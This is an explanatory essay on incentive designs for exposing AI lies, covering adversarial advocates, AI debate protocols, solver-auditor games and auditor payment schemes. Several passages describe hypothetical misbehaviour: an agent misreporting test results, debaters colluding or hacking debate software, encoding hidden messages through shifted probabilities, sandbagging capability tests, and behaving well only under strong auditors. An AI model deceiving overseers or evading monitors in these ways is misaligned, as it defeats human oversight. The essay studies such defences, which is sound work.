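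Suppose an agent claims that its changes made a program faster, and a customer disputes this. Searching for evidence that supports the claim costs $10 and succeeds 40% of the time. Searching for evidence against it costs the same and is just as likely to succeed, whatever the other search finds. If only one side has evidence, a judge rules for that side. If both sides or neither have evidence, the judge leaves the matter open.

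A bonus for an open verdict would reward a single investigator for doing nothing, so the investigator gets one only when the judge upholds or rejects the claim. Searching one side gives a 40% chance of the bonus. Searching both sides gives a 48% chance (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because the second search sometimes turns up evidence that cancels out the first. The second search costs $10 and adds only eight percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $125 to make it worthwhile. At $125, the investigator collects $60 on average for $20 of work. An investigator who finds evidence on both sides can still secure the bonus by hiding what they found on one side.

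The alternative is to hire two advocates, one paid only if the judge upholds the claim and the other only if the judge rejects it. An advocate wins only if their own search succeeds and the opponent's fails, which happens 24% of the time. A fee of about $42 is therefore enough to make each of them search, and the two together cost $20 on average, exactly the cost of the work. To win, the opposing advocate now needs the evidence that would have lost the neutral investigator a bonus.

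More generally, let a search cost *K* and succeed with probability *x*. The smallest payments that get both sides searched are

*K* / [*x*(1 − 2*x*)] for the neutral investigator, and

*K* / [*x*(1 − *x*)] for each advocate.

The bonus the investigator needs grows without limit as *x* approaches one half. Once *x* reaches one half, a second search no longer improves the chance of a bonus, so no bonus is large enough to motivate one. The advocates' fees stay finite for any *x* below 1.

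The advantage shrinks if someone can check how the investigator searched. A developer who uses an AI model as the investigator can see every file it opened and every command it ran, and might reward it for looking for evidence on both sides. But a record of a search doesn't show how carefully the model read what it found. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the theory to contracts that pay for the information itself and still finds that partisan agents cost less than impartial ones.

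The example also assumes that advocates can hide evidence but can't invent it. Language models can easily invent plausible evidence, so a judge who can't check sources might do worse with two eager advocates than with one lazy investigator. Experiments are needed to find out how well real judges cope.

### When few statements matter

Another argument for adversaries is that most statements aren't worth checking. Lemley (2001), in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, made this case about US patents. An examiner spent about 18 hours on each application and approved many inventions that didn't deserve a patent. When courts ruled on a patent's validity, they found it invalid 46% of the time. But at most about 2% of patents ever led to a lawsuit, and Lemley guessed that owners sued over or earned royalties from only about 5%. Nearly two-thirds lapsed early because their owners stopped paying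 the fees.

Lemley estimated that doubling the time patent examiners spend would cost $1.52 billion a year. If the extra time reduced the number of patents by 10%, it would save 10% of the $2.62 billion spent on lawsuits and licensing, or $262 million. Even if it eliminated every patent that a court would have rejected, the saving would be only $1.21 billion. It would be cheaper to let bad patents through and examine the few that people fought over, on which lawyers and experts already spent hundreds or even thousands of hours.

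The same arithmetic applies to AI output. Suppose a system gives a million answers, and checking each one costs $1, for a total of $1,000,000. If only 2% matter enough for anyone to contest, and each contest costs $20, leaving the job to adversaries costs $400,000. Adversaries remain cheaper unless finding the lies late adds more than $600,000 of harm, or $30 for each of the 20,000 contested answers. If one in ten of those answers is false, the threshold is $300 per false answer, and a single deleted database could do many times that much harm.

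The comparison also depends on the price of a check. If each check costs 40 cents, checking every answer costs the same as contesting the 2%. A patent examiner has to search old publications by hand, but an automatic check of an agent's log costs very little. Lemley's argument is therefore weak for claims a program can check and stronger for claims that need an expert's time.

Lemley acknowledged that an average of 8.6 years passed between the grant of a litigated patent and a final ruling on it, but slower examination would have delayed all 275,000 applications a year. He also considered companies that pay the owner of a bad patent because paying is cheaper than fighting, and put the avoidable cost at no more than $443 million a year. Adding that to the $262 million still doesn't justify the extra examination.

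### Would more examination pay for itself?

Many of Lemley's figures were guesses, as he acknowledged. In *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, Frakes and Wasserman (2019) replaced several of them with estimates from 3.9 million applications. The patent office gives examiners less time per application as they are promoted. For inventions in artificial intelligence, the allowance falls from about 45 hours for a junior examiner to 23 for a senior one. Frakes and Wasserman compared the same examiners before and after promotion and found that they granted more patents when they had less time. Patent offices in Europe and Japan were less likely to approve the matching applications, which suggests that many of the extra patents were mistakes.

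| Effect of doubling examiners' time | Lemley | Frakes and Wasserman |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $1.52 billion | $660 million |
| Reduction in patents granted | 10% | 27% |
| Reduction in litigation costs | 10% | 44% |
| Applicants' legal fees | Higher | $301 million lower |
| Total savings per year | $262 million | $904 million |

On these figures, more examination would pay for itself, but the result depends heavily on legal fees. Lemley assumed that stricter examiners would make more work for applicants' lawyers, while Frakes and Wasserman estimate that examiners with more time would need fewer rounds of argument. Without the saving in legal fees, the benefits come to $603 million, slightly less than the estimated cost of $660 million. A reviewer on the legal website Jotwell also asks whether the office could hire enough examiners of similar quality and whether the cost estimate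 is too low. However, the calculation leaves out the harm that bad patents do by raising prices and blocking inventions.

In a companion study, Frakes and Wasserman (2019) found that invalid patents are substantially more likely than valid ones to end up in court. This partly supports Lemley's case, since lawsuits tend to reach the patents that most need scrutiny. But it also means that an examiner who stops a bad patent prevents more lawsuits than the average patent would cause.

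People may not contest even a bad patent. The economist Joseph Farrell and the law professor Robert Merges argued in 2004 that there is often a "grave imbalance of incentives" between a patent's owner and a possible challenger (quoted in IPBiz, *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO*, 2004). A challenger who wins frees every competitor from the patent but pays the legal bills alone. Likewise, a user who lost $15 because of a false AI answer won't spend $20 to contest it, even if a ruling would protect thousands of other users.

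Cheaper procedures can help while they remain available. Inter partes review lets the patent office cancel a patent after granting it, and until recently it was about as important as the courts. The Federal Lawyer's *A Blast to the Past* (2026) reports that rule changes since 2025 have limited its role. If an AI company relaxed its own checks because customers could cheaply dispute false answers, a similar change would leave those customers with neither protection.

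### Victims who never find out

Unlike a bad patent, a false AI answer does nothing to alert its victim, and this difference matters more than any of these numbers. A bad patent usually does little harm until its owner demands money, and the demand alerts someone with a reason to fight. A false AI answer can do harm as soon as someone believes it. A patient who skips a useful treatment because a chatbot misreported a study may never connect the illness to the answer.

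This also distorts the cost comparison. Suppose that in the earlier example only half of the people with an answer worth contesting realise it. They contest 10,000 answers instead of 20,000, and the cost of relying on adversaries falls from $400,000 to $200,000 because more lies go uncaught.

Adversaries other than victims, such as competitors, journalists and professional investigators, could search for false answers that nobody has complained about, if they could see the logs and expected to earn enough. But most logs of AI use contain private work, and the people who can already read them are mostly the customer, the company and its evaluators.

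## How AI debate pays an opponent to expose a lie

In AI debate, the adversary is another AI system, which can read private logs and doesn't have to wait for a victim to complain. During training, an opponent of about equal ability attacks a system's answer. Only the winner earns a reward, as with Dewatripont and Tirole's two advocates, so the opponent gains whenever it exposes a lie that the judge would otherwise have believed. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method, which relies on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. That claim may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

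### Narrowing the dispute to one step

Both systems see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and after a fixed number of turns the judge decides which system gave the most true, useful information. Neither has to lie, because each chooses its own answer and the two may agree.

Suppose the coding agent says its tests passed when it never ran them. The opponent replies that the log contains no test run. The agent then has to point to the command that ran the tests, and it cites line 212. The opponent answers that line 212 only lists the test files. The judge can see which system is right by reading that line, without reading the several thousand others. The agent can't then cite a different line, because a debater that drops one argument for another loses.

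A debate can be this short because it follows a single line of argument. The full case for an answer includes every objection and every reply, but if the opponent's best objection fails, its weaker ones would probably fail too. The judge still needs some evidence that neither side can fake. Irving and colleagues point out that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever shows the coin. Similarly, line 212 would not be reliable evidence if the agent could edit its own log.

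An opponent can't refute every false claim by pointing at one line. Suppose the agent reports that 1,012 of 1,024 tests passed, when only 1,011 did. The opponent asks how many passed in each half of the list. The agent's two numbers have to add up to 1,012, so at least one of them is wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, and the agent splits that half and gives a count for each part. After ten splits they disagree about a single test, and the judge runs it.

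Debate also guards against one system bribing the other, because one's gain is exactly the other's loss and no bargain could leave both better off. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both systems when both are honest, but nobody can define honesty precisely in advance, and the two might collude on lies that fit together. The researchers also warned that a capable enough system might hack the debate software so that both sides always win.

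The opponent may get worse at exposing lies over time. Once both systems have learned to be honest, neither has lies to practise on, so one of them can go back to lying and win for a while. Training against older versions of the opponent sometimes prevents this. After training, the developer can use a system's answers without running a debate for each one, so the lies that the opponent exposed did damage only during training.

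### What a perfect debate could settle

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to work out how many more questions a judge could answer with the help of debate. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, this judge can answer only questions that can be solved within that limit. If an AI system shows it a solution, it can also answer questions whose solutions are easy to check, such as a sudoku.

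Adding an opponent who can object, then a reply to the objection, and so on, lets the judge settle harder questions. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, perfect debaters let the judge settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is counting the prime numbers below 2<sup>300</sup>. There are more numbers to check than atoms in the observable universe, but the debaters can halve the range 300 times to reach a single number, which the judge can quickly test for primality.

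The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which could take unlimited computing power, and that the judge never makes a mistake. It doesn't show that training will find those perfect strategies. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and a debate may depend on a premise that both systems accept but the judge doesn't.

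### Stopping the debate at the disputed step

If the honest side needs unlimited computing power to win, a real system could lose while telling the truth. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates in which the honest side needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

In the simplest version, the defender writes out every step of its work, the opponent points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The protocol also lets the judge or a debater cross-examine separate copies of a system, which can't see the rest of the debate. This makes it harder for a system that invents its answers as it goes along to keep them consistent.

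Steps that need human judgement are harder to check because people disagree, so the defender reports a probability for each one. Suppose it is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out studies with clear flaws. For one study, it reports a 75% chance that a person would find such a flaw. The opponent can accept this estimate or stop the debate. If it stops the debate, the judge asks human raters that one question, and the defender wins if close to 75% of them find a clear flaw.

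If the opponent doesn't challenge the step, a random draw with those odds decides whether the study counts as flawed. Irving and colleagues left this kind of step as an open problem, because a debater that controlled the draws could make each step look plausible while leading to a very unlikely conclusion. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' method, each system gets a random number from a separate copy of the other. The two numbers together determine the draw, so neither system can control it.

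The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the work, but it can still be enormous. Let *K* measure how much the conclusion depends on precise judgements: if the probability of every judgement shifts by one percentage point, the probability of the conclusion shifts by at most *K* points. The protocol sets *d* = 150*K*, and when the opponent stops the debate, the judge collects

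192 × *d*² × ln 100

judgements of the disputed step. Even with *K* = 1, that is about 20 million, because the judge has to detect an error of a sixth of a percentage point. These constants are there to make the proof work, and a practical version could presumably use far fewer judgements. But the theorem alone doesn't show that a few would be enough.

### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits (single 0s or 1s) a judge has to read. Suppose a computation has *s* simple steps, each of which combines two bits into one. The defender writes down the result of every step, and the opponent gives the number of a step that it disputes. The judge reads that number, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and then the disputed result and its two inputs. The total is

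log₂ *s* + 3,

or 23 bits for a million steps and 33 for a billion.

No judge can do much better. If a judge reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on those it has already read, there are fewer than 2<sup>ℓ</sup> positions it could possibly read. When the right answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must be able to reach all million positions, which requires reading about 20 bits. Choosing positions at random saves at most about three bits.

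Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that a judge can settle every problem that efficient debate can settle while reading an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. For a million-bit question, that logarithm is about 20, but the judge may have to read several times that many bits. If checking the debate would normally take *n*³ steps for a question of *n* bits, the formula gives 63 bits for a million-bit question.

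The number of bits is a poor measure of how hard they are to judge. One bit might record whether a medical study is flawed, and an expert could need a day to decide. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge whose reasoning is a known program. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge could still read so few bits with weaker debaters or with questions about human values.

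### Flaws that neither side can find

In all of these debates, the opponent has to know which step is wrong. Writing out the work in steps that a person could check makes the flaw easier to find. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a forum post, explains that these steps can be far too long to write out, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. The debaters would then have to write out only the disputed part, as in the halving of the test list. This allows an *obfuscated argument*, a false case with a flaw that neither side can locate.

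Suppose the defender claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time. The defender divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Nine of the claims are true. The opponent knows one is false but can only guess which. If it guesses right, the defender divides that range into ten more, and the opponent has to guess again. It would need about 300 correct guesses in a row to reach a factor.

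This example is artificial, because a judge could run the fast test too. But Barnes and Christiano ran into the problem unexpectedly when they tested debate with human debaters in *Debate update*. The same problem could arise in software if an agent wrote code with a failure that neither it nor its opponent could trace. The UK's AI Security Institute considers the problem a central obstacle. Its paper *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists three things that debate still needs: a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and some guarantee that training explores enough strategies.

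An opponent that guesses among ten claims at each of five levels finds the flaw on average once in 100,000 debates. To deter the lie, the penalty would have to be about 100,000 times what the liar gains when the lie goes undetected.

### Paying the defender to find the opponent's errors

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the opponent's task. The defender, now called the prover, still breaks its claim into smaller claims. The opponent, now called the estimator, only gives the probability that each smaller claim is true and no longer has to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. If the prover gets the direction right, its reward increases with the size of the error.

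With the 600-digit number, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it. It then gives each of the prover's ten claims a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't find the factor either, so it will probably choose a range without one, where the estimate is off by ten percentage points. If the prover divides that range into ten, the estimator gives each part a 1% chance of containing a factor, and its error falls to one point. The prover gets little reward, even though the estimator never found the flaw.

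The estimator can't win by doubting everything, because an honest prover can follow the estimator's errors down to a claim that a human judges directly. The rewards grow with each round, so the prover gains more when the estimator is finally caught than it lost earlier. The prover also earns a small reward at the start if the estimator believes its answer, which is almost all a dishonest prover can hope to gain.

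An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the smaller claims can't do much damage to the conclusion. Suppose each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the chance that the conclusion is wrong is then at most

ρ × ε.

If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find it works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. But if an argument has 100 steps and fails when any one of them fails, ρ is 100. A 1% chance of error in each step could then make the conclusion certain to be wrong, if exactly one step fails each time, but not always the same one.

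A dishonest prover gains nothing from an unstable argument, because the estimator can still give it a low probability. But honest provers also lose when their arguments are correct but unstable, which in law enforcement would be called false positives. The claim "All 400 tests passed" is unstable because a single failure makes it false, so a program that reruns the tests would be a better check than debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and debate for fuzzier ones.

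The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge can be wrong about a particular one. The computation the estimator needs includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of smaller claims at each step. That factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so the prover has to split its argument into very few parts at a time. In July 2026, a revised version of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

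### Refusing arguments that are too fragile

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the estimates with a simpler rule. The opponent can either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the defender loses at once, or pick one of the smaller claims at random to debate further.

Suppose the defender says that 66 of 99 papers support a method, and that a majority would be enough to justify using it. If the majority doesn't support it, at least 17 of the 66 claims must be false, so an opponent that checks one at random has slightly more than a one-in-four chance of finding a false one. If the defender claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single false claim could overturn the majority, and the opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new rule, the opponent can reject that argument as too sensitive to a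 single error.

This protocol handles the same problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee holds for each question separately. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does. In the earlier protocol, the estimator's winning strategy depends on how the prover lies, so training has to keep adjusting that strategy to the prover.

The opponent can still miss most lies. If settling each paper's correctness takes further debate, the argument might go through five levels. With a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim at each level, the opponent is guaranteed only a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie. About 3,000 debates would give a 95% chance of at least one catch. Checking everything would take far more work, because splitting each claim into 99 parts at five levels produces 9.5 billion claims. Alternatively, the developer could make the penalty more than 1,024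 times the gain from lying. A penalty that large could work because a model, unlike a small contractor, can't run out of money, and an honest defender with a stable argument would never incur it.

That holds only if the judge makes no mistakes. If the judge got one in 1,000 final claims wrong, an honest defender would lose by mistake about as often as a liar would lose by being caught, and both would face the huge penalty.

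Cleverer rules won't remove the need for so many checks. Li and colleagues proved that, for any protocol that can only ask people questions and use the answers, the number of human judgements needed to find a flaw must grow as ρ<sup>*d*</sup>, where *d* is now the number of levels. To need fewer, a protocol would have to use some knowledge of how people reach their judgements, which no theory of debate has yet done.

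### A correct verdict with a hidden message

Debate rewards the opponent for exposing lies that would change the verdict. A debater that is right about the main question can still mislead the judge about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater that has to show that a bridge is unsafe but also tries to make the judge think that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can win the correct verdict without saying anything false, by using evidence that points toward neglect and leaving out equally good evidence that doesn't.

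Whether this is dishonest depends on what the debater has reason to believe. If its evidence suggests that a flood damaged the bridge, it has implied something false, which is an honesty failure. But the opponent has no reason to object if exposing the slant wouldn't win the debate. Irving and colleagues suggested telling judges to punish misleading statements even when they don't affect the answer. That would give the opponent a reason to object, if it could show that a selection of true statements was misleading.

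Holland and colleagues measured how much a debater could convey in the 2023 protocol, where the defender reports a probability for each step. Their debater has a hidden message with two possible values, such as "neglect" and "not neglect". It adds a small amount Δ to every probability to send one value and subtracts Δ to send the other. The opponent allows for some random error in the reports, so it has no grounds to stop the debate if Δ is less than 1/(16*d*), where *d* = 150*K* as before. The shift changes the debater's chance of winning by little more than one percentage point.

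Each report conveys almost nothing, but the random draws that follow all lean the same way. Over *T* rounds, the information conveyed grows at least in proportion to

Δ² × *T*,

until the judge's record contains roughly the whole message. Doubling the number of rounds therefore doubles the information, and doubling the shift quadruples it. With *K* = 1, the largest safe shift is about 0.04 percentage points. At that size, Δ² × *T* reaches 1 after about 5.8 million rounds, though the theorem leaves out a constant factor that could change this number considerably. Each round produces one bit, so this is about 720,000 characters of text, roughly the length of a long novel. A short debate would leak much less this way.

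As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge a pattern of reports as well as a single report. The judge compares the defender's last *W* reports with human judgements and averages the differences, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. Honest errors tend to cancel out in this average, which leaves any constant shift visible. An honest defender of a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a defender that shifts every report by 1/(*d*√*W*) or more wins at most one in 150 debates.

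This guarantee covers none of the previously safe shifts unless *W* is greater than 256, and the judge has to check every report in that window, whereas debate was attractive because the judge had to check only one. A defender might also avoid detection by alternating upward and downward shifts in a pattern that carries the message, since their average would stay close to zero. The remedy also wouldn't help with the bridge, where the debater misleads through its choice of evidence and all of its reports can be accurate.

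## The case for combining paid adversaries with an evaluator

In debate, the opponent gains exactly what the liar loses, so a developer can't pay the opponent more without also punishing the liar more. In a third position, an adversary searches for lies, an evaluator decides whether each accusation is right, and the developer sets the adversary's reward separately from the liar's penalty. Polinsky similarly suggested paying enforcers an amount different from the fine. US whistleblower law already combines adversaries with an evaluator to some extent, since the government screens the suits that private people bring on its behalf.

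Splitting the work can also save money. *Alignment as Equilibrium Design* (Hazan, 2026) compares the evaluator's ruling to a human trial, which is accurate but expensive. An AI auditor reads every answer, and normally only the answers it flags go to trial. Hazan and three other researchers also developed the solver-auditor game, which shows how each side's reward affects the other's behaviour.

### What each reward controls

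In this game, the auditor chooses which of the solver's answers to send to a judge, which is assumed for now to make no mistakes. Suppose the solver is the coding agent reporting on its tests, and after ordinary training it still gains 0.5 from a false report. Its reward for a report that passes is 2 higher than its reward for one that an audit exposes. The auditor earns 1 for each lie it catches, loses 0.2 for each audit, and loses another 0.6 if the report is honest.

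If a share *h* of the reports is honest, an audit earns the auditor on average

(1 − *h*) × 1 − *h* × 0.6 − 0.2,

which is zero when half the reports are honest. If more than half are honest, training pushes the auditor to audit less. The solver, for its part, gains nothing by lying once the auditor checks a quarter of the reports, because a 25% chance of losing 2 cancels the gain of 0.5. In general, Agarwal and colleagues find that

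honesty rate = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-positive cost)

audit rate = gain from deceiving / gap between reward and punishment.

These two rates form a *mixed equilibrium*, in which each side switches between two actions and neither can earn more by changing its own rate.

The solver's punishment doesn't appear in the formula for honesty, so increasing it doesn't change how honest the solver ends up. Suppose the developer doubles the gap to 4. The expected punishment for lying now exceeds the gain, so at first the solver lies less. The auditor then catches fewer lies and loses reward on its audits, so it cuts back until it audits only 12.5% of reports. At that rate the expected punishment is 0.5 again, and the solver earns as much by lying as by being honest.

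Raising the catch reward to 3 works better, because the auditor then has a reason to keep auditing until 78% of reports are honest.

| | Honest reports | Reports audited | Unaudited lies, as a share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Gap doubled to 4 | 50% | 12.5% | 43.8% |
| Catch reward raised to 3 | 78% | 25% | 16.7% |

Doubling the punishment lets more lies through, since the solver lies as often as before and the auditor checks half as often. Raising the catch reward increases honesty, but with diminishing returns. Reaching 90% honesty takes a reward of 7.4, and reaching 99% takes 79.4.

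The political scientist George Tsebelis described this "paradox of penalties" in work on crime around 1990. In laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues cite, people inspected less when punishments were higher, as the theory predicts. But offenders responded to the punishments more than the theory predicts, so harsher penalties probably do deter people to some extent.

### Why the rewards have to change

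Nothing holds the two sides at the equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues cite mathematical results showing that learning systems can circle an equilibrium without settling, so honesty and auditing might keep rising and falling. The solver's gain from deceiving can also change during training, which changes the right audit rate.

They therefore let a program, the controller, adjust the rewards. It chooses among eight reward tables. One rewards the auditor more for catching errors, for example, and another penalises false alarms more heavily. The controller trains both models under one table for a while and then scores them on separate problems. A correct answer scores highest, a caught error scores less, and declining to answer earns a little. An uncaught error loses a lot. The controller then picks tables that have scored well recently more often, but keeps trying the others.

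The models need time to adapt to each table. With about the same total training, 40 long rounds gave better results than 80 shorter ones, and 160 very short rounds gave the worst, though this comparison uses only one run of each.

### A test on programming problems

Agarwal and colleagues used copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, as both solver and auditor. The solver read a programming problem and either wrote a program or declined. The auditor read the problem and the program, then either stayed silent or wrote one test that the program would fail if it was faulty. The problem's own tests, which neither model saw, acted as the judge.

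They compared the controller with three other methods that used the same number of training steps. One kept the controller's default reward table throughout. Another gave both models simple right-or-wrong rewards, and the last trained a solver with no auditor.

Before training, 61.9% of the solver's responses to held-out problems were wrong programs. Training with the controller reduced this to 28.6%, compared with 59.8% with the default table, 60.8% with right-or-wrong rewards and 62.2% when the solver was trained alone. The controller's rate was therefore 52% lower than the best alternative. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming-contest problems, the share of wrong programs was 56.75% with the controller, 32% lower than the 84% with right-or-wrong rewards.

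The incentive problem appeared in the training run with the default table. A little over halfway through, the auditor was silent about 99.7% of programs. The solver had improved, so checking earned the auditor a reward less often. The table also made silence safe, because the auditor lost nothing for ignoring a faulty program but lost 0.15 for writing a test that missed the fault. With the auditor silent, a wrong program earned the solver 0.1, the same as declining, so the solver had no reason to decline.

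Much of the controller's success came from the solver declining more often. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer every held-out problem, it failed 86% of those it would have declined, compared with 58% overall, so it was mostly avoiding problems it would have got wrong. On LiveCodeBench it declined so often that it solved fewer problems than the solver trained with right-or-wrong rewards, and its overall score was lower than the untrained model's.

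A developer can cut wrong answers without an auditor. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone and gave it a reward of 0.1 for declining, only 1% of its responses were wrong programs, but it declined 97.5% of the problems and solved 1.5%.

It is also unclear how much the auditor contributed. Adding one under right-or-wrong rewards barely changed the share of wrong programs, and none of the comparisons adjusted the rewards of a solver that had no auditor. Agarwal and colleagues also paired models from different stages of training. The final solver scored 0.213 with the final auditor and 0.176 with an untrained one, while an untrained solver with the final auditor scored only 0.085. So by the end of training, most of the benefit came from the solver. That would be a good outcome if pressure from the auditor had improved the solver, but the experiment can't show that it did.

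Each result comes from a single training run, and programming problems have unusually clear right answers. A test of lying would also need a solver that has seen its program fail and can either admit the failure or hide it.

### What the judge has to get right

A commenter on Hazan's post objected that many alignment methods work well if a reliable way to settle disputes already exists. The harder problem is getting a model to behave well where nobody can check it.

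Agarwal and colleagues extend their theory to judges who make mistakes. Suppose the judge condemns 80% of false reports but also 20% of honest ones. Lying then raises the chance of punishment in an audit by only 60 percentage points, so the auditor has to check about 42% of reports to deter lying as much as checking 25% would with a judge who made no mistakes. If the judge condemned honest and false reports equally often, no amount of auditing would deter lying.

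A poor judge also makes high catch rewards dangerous. Even if every report is honest, the auditor wins one audit in five. With its other payoffs unchanged, the auditor profits from auditing everything once the catch reward exceeds 3.4, and the judge then condemns 200 of every 1,000 honest reports. Raising the catch reward was the change that made the solver more honest in the simple game, but with this judge it also rewards the auditor for false accusations.

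The evaluator must also check the auditor, since an auditor may miss lies or deliberately ignore them. Agarwal and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a protocol in which the judge reviews every flagged answer and a random share of the rest. Neither model can tell which unflagged answers the judge will review. If the judge finds a lie that the auditor let through, both models can lose reward.

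Random review also gives the developer an estimate of how many lies the auditor misses. Suppose the auditor flags 100 of 1,000 reports, and the judge finds that 60 of those 100 are lies. The judge also reviews a random 45 of the other 900 reports (5%) and finds two more lies. Each of these two represents 20, so the estimate is 40 missed lies and 100 lies in total. The estimate is imprecise, because one more lie among the 45 would have raised the estimated number of missed lies to 60.

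The developer could also plant lies for the auditor to find. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2012 proof by the economist David Rahman that occasional planted violations can keep a monitor honest even when monitoring takes effort and only the monitor knows what it saw.

### Paying auditors who find nothing

Planted lies and random reviews give an auditor a reason to keep looking when real lies are rare. So does paying for good auditing whether or not it catches anybody. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models a government that pays private auditors to check AI companies. A good auditor detects 60% of unsafe behaviour and a poor one detects none, but good auditing costs one unit more. The companies can tell good auditors from poor ones but the government can't, so companies may learn to behave safely only when their auditor is good.

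Under what Bova and colleagues call *adversarial incentives*, the government pays only for catches. Under *vigilant incentives*, it pays every auditor but takes the money back if it discovers unsafe behaviour that the auditor missed. Their formulas give these profits when the payment is 1.2:

| | Good auditor | Poor auditor |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies behave only when the auditor is good** | | |
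| Paid for catches | −1 | 0 |
| Paid for vigilance | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Companies are always unsafe** | | |
| Paid for catches | −0.28 | 0 |
| Paid for vigilance | −0.57 | 0 |

When auditors are paid for catching unsafe companies, a good auditor scares companies into behaving and then has none left to catch. In simulations with 50 auditors and 50 companies, auditors learned not to spend money on good methods, and the companies stayed unsafe. Larger payments for catching them didn't help. Many more auditors invested in good methods under "vigilant incentives", which paid them for keeping companies safe.

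The lower half of the table shows a weakness of paying for vigilance. When every company is unsafe, a good auditor loses more under vigilant incentives because it keeps the money only if it catches both competing companies, which happens 36% of the time. This partly explains why the simulated market was slow to become safe.

Bova and colleagues also tried mixing the two. Good auditing collapsed when catches accounted for 20% of the incentive but survived at 10%. The reason may be the reduced budget more than the mixing. Taking 20% from a payment of 1.2 leaves 0.96, which no longer covers the extra cost of a good audit, while taking 10% leaves 1.08, which still does. A government that kept the full 1.2 and added a reward for catches might avoid the collapse.

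They also object that paying for catches might lead auditors to exaggerate or invent violations, and companies to see auditors as enemies. Bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting security flaws, tend to work well despite paying only for finds. But companies choose to offer bounties, and they usually aren't penalized when someone finds a flaw.

The solver-auditor game supports the opposite conclusion about larger catch rewards because its liar has different information. The companies in Bova and colleagues' work know how good their auditor is before they decide how to behave, whereas the solver can't tell which of its answers the auditor will check, so it still tells some lies for the auditor to catch. A real AI model may be somewhere in between, since researchers have found that leading models can distinguish tests from real use much better than chance. If a model can recognise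 a strong auditor and behave well only in front of it, larger catch rewards may achieve little.

### Abilities that an agent can hide but not fake

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study how to set rewards for AI agents when the designer doesn't know their preferences or abilities. They assume that an agent can hide an ability by deliberately failing a test (*sandbagging*) but can't fake an ability it lacks.

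Suppose a company uses a capability test to set spending limits for purchasing agents, and the right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. A highly capable agent overspends by $300 whenever it can, and the best limit for it is $700. A less capable agent overspends by only $100 but can't handle purchases above $800, so the company can safely give it a limit of $800. The capable agent would then fail the test on purpose to get the higher limit. If the more capable agent overspent less than the other, the test would work perfectly, because the less capable agent couldn't pass it.

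The same asymmetry applies to a paid auditor, which can hide a lie it has found but can't fake a catch, because it can't produce a test that a working program really fails. A reward for proven catches is therefore hard to cheat if the judge can check the proof. But an auditor paid for reporting no problems can easily cheat unless someone else reviews the same work, which is why vigilant incentives depend on the government's own monitoring.

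Bergemann and colleagues also describe *peer scoring*, which can work without a judge who knows the truth. Suppose two AI reviewers examine a report. Half of all reports are true, and then neither reviewer sees a fault. If the report is false, exactly one of them sees the fault, and either is equally likely to be the one. Each reviewer's score depends on what both of them say:

| | Other reviewer reports no fault | Other reviewer reports a fault |
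|---|---|---|
| **Reports no fault** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **Reports a fault** | 1 | −1 |

A reviewer who sees a fault knows that the other reviewer doesn't, so it earns 1 by reporting the fault and 7/9 by hiding it. A reviewer who sees nothing thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other sees nothing either. That reviewer earns 5/9 on average by telling the truth and 1/3 by inventing a fault. Honesty is therefore best for each reviewer as long as the other is honest.

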